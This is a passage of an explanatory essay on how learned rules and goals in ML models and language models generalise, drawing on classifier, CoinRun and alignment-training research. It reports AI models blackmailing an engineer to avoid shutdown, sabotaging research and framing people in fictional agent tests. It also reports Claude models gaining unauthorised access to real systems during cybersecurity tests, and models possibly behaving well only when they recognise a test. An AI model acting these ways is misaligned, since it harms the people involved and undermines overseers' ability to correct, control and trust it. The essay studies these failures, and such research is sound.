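One argument is that goal misgeneralisation can be worse than a loss of skill. An agent that loses its skill in a new situation can cause accidents, but one that keeps its skill and pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. It may also be harder to notice because the agent still acts competently, much as a network that follows colour in Coloured MNIST is just as confident when colour misleads it. This argument is about how bad the outcomes could get, and accidents can be serious too. A video game experiment can show that an agent keeps its skill while pursuing the wrong goal, but not how much harm would follow.

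### Bad behaviour that spreads

Experiments on language models provide evidence that dispositions, including harmful ones, can carry over to situations very different from those in training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the best-known case, by Betley and colleagues earlier that year. They fine-tuned (further trained) language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

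Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material, didn't have this effect, so flawed code alone can't explain the result. One plausible reading is that the models learned something about what kind of assistant would give such code to an unsuspecting user. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* presents the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training, which would mean the models mainly lost a good disposition rather than gained a bad one. Either way, the effect spread far beyond the training examples, as it did when a preference for an animal was passed on through number sequences.

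### Giving advice and taking action

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow set of examples, good behaviour might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic, which makes Claude, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional tests where they worked as agents, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of those models' alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend, had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools.

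The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They measured the amount of training in tokens.

| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
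| A larger set of those | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, training on the conversations in the last row, where the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, reduced the model's own misbehaviour as an agent. It used about a twenty-eighth as much data as training on dilemmas that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on audits kept separate from training.

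The result depended on more than the subject of the conversations. A model had also rewritten each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%. The researchers also tried selecting training examples with the model that normally scores Claude's answers, but this worked even less well than the simple selection in the second row. They think the scoring model was unreliable about what counts as appropriate in such situations. The correct label for a digit, by contrast, is still clear when the font is new.

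In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories of AIs behaving well also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Some irrelevant details still affected behavior. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name doesn't change what the AI should do, so it corresponds to style in the digit experiments.

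It is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use, because a model that can distinguish a test from ordinary work could behave well only in the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses this concern with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose measured misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. Kutasov and colleagues had trained that model on dilemmas resembling the tests, and they report that it misbehaves in very different situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Their experimental models couldn't have recognised the blackmail scenario from earlier training, because Anthropic published it after that training, but the models could still have learned that contrived dilemmas call for good behaviour.

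### How typical is the good result?

Lindsey (2026) is less favourable in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also from Anthropic, judging that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment covers many attempts, while *Teaching Claude Why* highlights the methods that worked best. The two are compatible, since even in that study the obvious method reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%.

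Evidence from other developers is also mixed. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their training examples weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

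*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributes the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

### Does a preference for simple rules favour good behaviour?

Some optimists expect good behaviour to generalise because training favours simple rules, and being honest everywhere seems simpler than being honest only in the kinds of conversation that occurred in training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, describes a related argument that AI systems might learn human values without missing a vital one. Earlier writers had feared that a designer would leave such a value out of an AI's goals, but learned models don't usually omit parts of what they learn. The essay cites Katja Grace's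 observation that image generators have no trouble producing realistic faces.

The digit evidence supports this only where the simplest rule that fits the training data is also the intended one. A preference for simple rules may help a network ignore an irrelevant mark in the corner of an image, but it also made networks rely on the digit and ignore the vehicle in Shah and colleagues' combined pictures. We can't tell from this evidence whether honesty is a simpler rule than saying what the person rating the answer wants to hear.

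*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that human values contain so many exceptions and fine distinctions that a rule satisfying the training examples only most of the time could be simpler. The paper uses a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to show how training could produce the simpler rule even if only the right rule fits all the training data.

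Suppose the simple, wrong solution has an average error higher by a, and the right solution is more complex by c, on a scale that the theory defines. After n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the wrong solution is roughly

c · log n − a · n

The first term grows more slowly than the second, so the right solution is eventually favoured. The wrong one is favoured while n / log n is less than c/a. With a = 0.001 and c = 50, that lasts until about 670,000 examples.

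This formula describes Bayesian inference, which considers every possible setting of the network's weights, and ordinary training only partly resembles it. Still, Shah and colleagues observed something similar when their networks relied on a simple cue over more accurate complex ones. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment with small transformers in which the simpler solution generalised and the more complex one had memorised its examples. Simplicity can therefore help or harm generalisation, depending on which rules compete.

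### Will hidden flaws disappear with better training?

A nearly correct rule can still have flaws that only unusual inputs reveal. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 disagreement about such flaws. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, expected learned functions to keep "weird squiggles", like those that adversarial examples expose, and thought that more computing power alone would not remove them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that adversarial training could probably make a large enough network robust, given enough data.

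The essay describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that shows such flaws can go undetected even in a large test. A network had to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on another with the same centre, 1.3 times as large. It made no errors on 10 million test points, but the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid. Most of the ellipsoid's axes ended inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so the network would misclassify some points on the spheres.

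Two other results favour Christiano's view. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on adversarial examples. Changes large enough to mislead it, such as deleting part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4, then started to make sense to people. Guy Gaziv and colleagues found that changes designed to mislead photograph classifiers trained in this way also changed what people reported seeing after a brief look. The essay tentatively concludes that removing the squiggles may be feasible.

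But Mu and Gilmer's brightened digits, which defeated adversarially trained MNIST networks, show how limited this kind of robustness can be.

A comment below the essay describes another difficulty in applying adversarial training to an AI's values. The method assumes that a tiny change to an image leaves its label the same, but we have no comparable rule for deciding which changes to a situation leave the right action the same. The essay also argues that a function that recognises good actions almost perfectly can still be unsafe if an AI uses it to search through vast numbers of unusual actions, because the search may find the few bad ones that the function wrongly rates as good.

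### Does competence carry over better than goals?

Nate Soares, whom Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, has warned that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". One argument for this is that an agent with mistaken beliefs about the world fails at its task and can find out why, whereas an agent with the wrong goal can achieve it without encountering any evidence that its designers intended a different one. Many kinds of training also reward competence, but only carefully designed training rewards the intended goal.

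CoinRun fits this claim, and so does another experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and earned rewards for using keys to open chests. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. The agent was still good at finding keys, but it pursued them for their own sake rather than just to open chests.

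Classifiers have no goals in this sense, but Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifier is a partial parallel. It had learned to recognise the birds but didn't use that skill properly in its answers. Retraining its last layer largely fixed the problem, so a gap between skill and use doesn't have to be permanent. The fix did require knowing the right answers and which cue was misleading.

Some writers support the claim with an analogy to evolution, which Langosco and colleagues also mention. Evolution selected for having descendants, yet people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Critics reply that evolution shaped the genes that guide human learning and did not train people's values directly. A modern person has also learned from a modern environment, unlike a system trained in one environment and then tested in a new one. This objection seems right to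 me, and the experiments with agents are better evidence than the analogy.

### Training for the situations one expects

If a classifier or agent learned the wrong rule because its training data never separated two cues, the natural remedy is to add examples that separate them. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues varied the target's position within a region in one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a cue until that region was quite large.

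Kutasov and colleagues advocate broader training for language models too. They added descriptions of tools to conversations where the tools were of no use, and gave the model more varied instructions. Its behaviour then improved faster, by a small but significant amount, in tests where it acted as an agent.

The digit and photograph results support broad training, though it helps mostly with changes resembling those added in training. In CoinRun, training on 100,000 varied levels did not help as long as the coin never moved. A designer therefore has to know which variations matter. Nobody has a list of these for an assistant comparable to the one for digits, which includes stroke width, colour and position. Adding high-stakes dilemmas to an assistant's training may instead teach it to recognise tests.

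The agent can also learn from new conditions. *CoinRun* describes a second agent that kept training on the altered levels without receiving any reward there. It went back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck. Like Ganin and Lempitsky's use of unlabelled house numbers, this requires access to the new conditions in advance.

### Should plans depend on untested generalisation?

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI involve training a system on cases people can check and then relying on it to behave well on cases they can't. Some alignment researchers argue that a plan should avoid this step, make it as small as possible, or test it thoroughly on cases where people know the answer.

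Research on classifiers gives good reason to be cautious about predicting how general AI systems will behave in new situations. Experts didn't foresee that adding shifted and mirrored digits to the training data would make a network worse at reading negative images of digits. Nor could researchers tell from a detector's excellent scores on held-out X-rays that it relied on the source of the image. Garg and colleagues proved that unlabelled cases can't determine a classifier's accuracy without assumptions about what has changed, and this also applies to any classifier that judges an assistant's behaviour.

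Taken literally, though, the rule would forbid almost any use of AI, because every real situation differs somewhat from the tests. Some situations also can't be tested safely, such as giving a system real control over a power grid. The rule is more useful as a reason to move in small steps and to keep some tests out of training. Kutasov and colleagues chose the blackmail test partly because it was unlike Claude's training, so improvement on it was some evidence of generalisation.

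### Equal scores, different mechanisms

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues doubt that testing can ever be enough, because two networks can perform equally well in tests but compute their answers differently, and then behave differently in new conditions. They conclude that alignment needs a theory of how training data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour.

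D'Amour and colleagues' work supports the premise well. Their copies of one network had different weaknesses that their nearly equal test scores did not reveal. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for values in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained language models on documents describing different intended characters, then gave the models identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, so the alignment examples they shared had not determined how they generalised.

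Different parts of a system can even learn different wrong rules. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which estimated the reward still to come. The critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level, and gave its highest values to positions beside it whether or not a coin was there. The actor had learned to move right, and when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, it went straight through in all 114 trials.

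It is less clear that safety requires a full theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the objection that practical methods have worked so far with the history of steam engines. Engineers built them by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) similarly considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

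Researchers found many of the classifier shortcuts without such a theory, by changing one cue at a time and seeing how the answers changed. This worked because they could guess which cues to change and knew the correct answers. The method becomes harder to use as systems take on tasks whose results people can't easily check. A partial understanding of a network's internals could then help by suggesting which cues to test.
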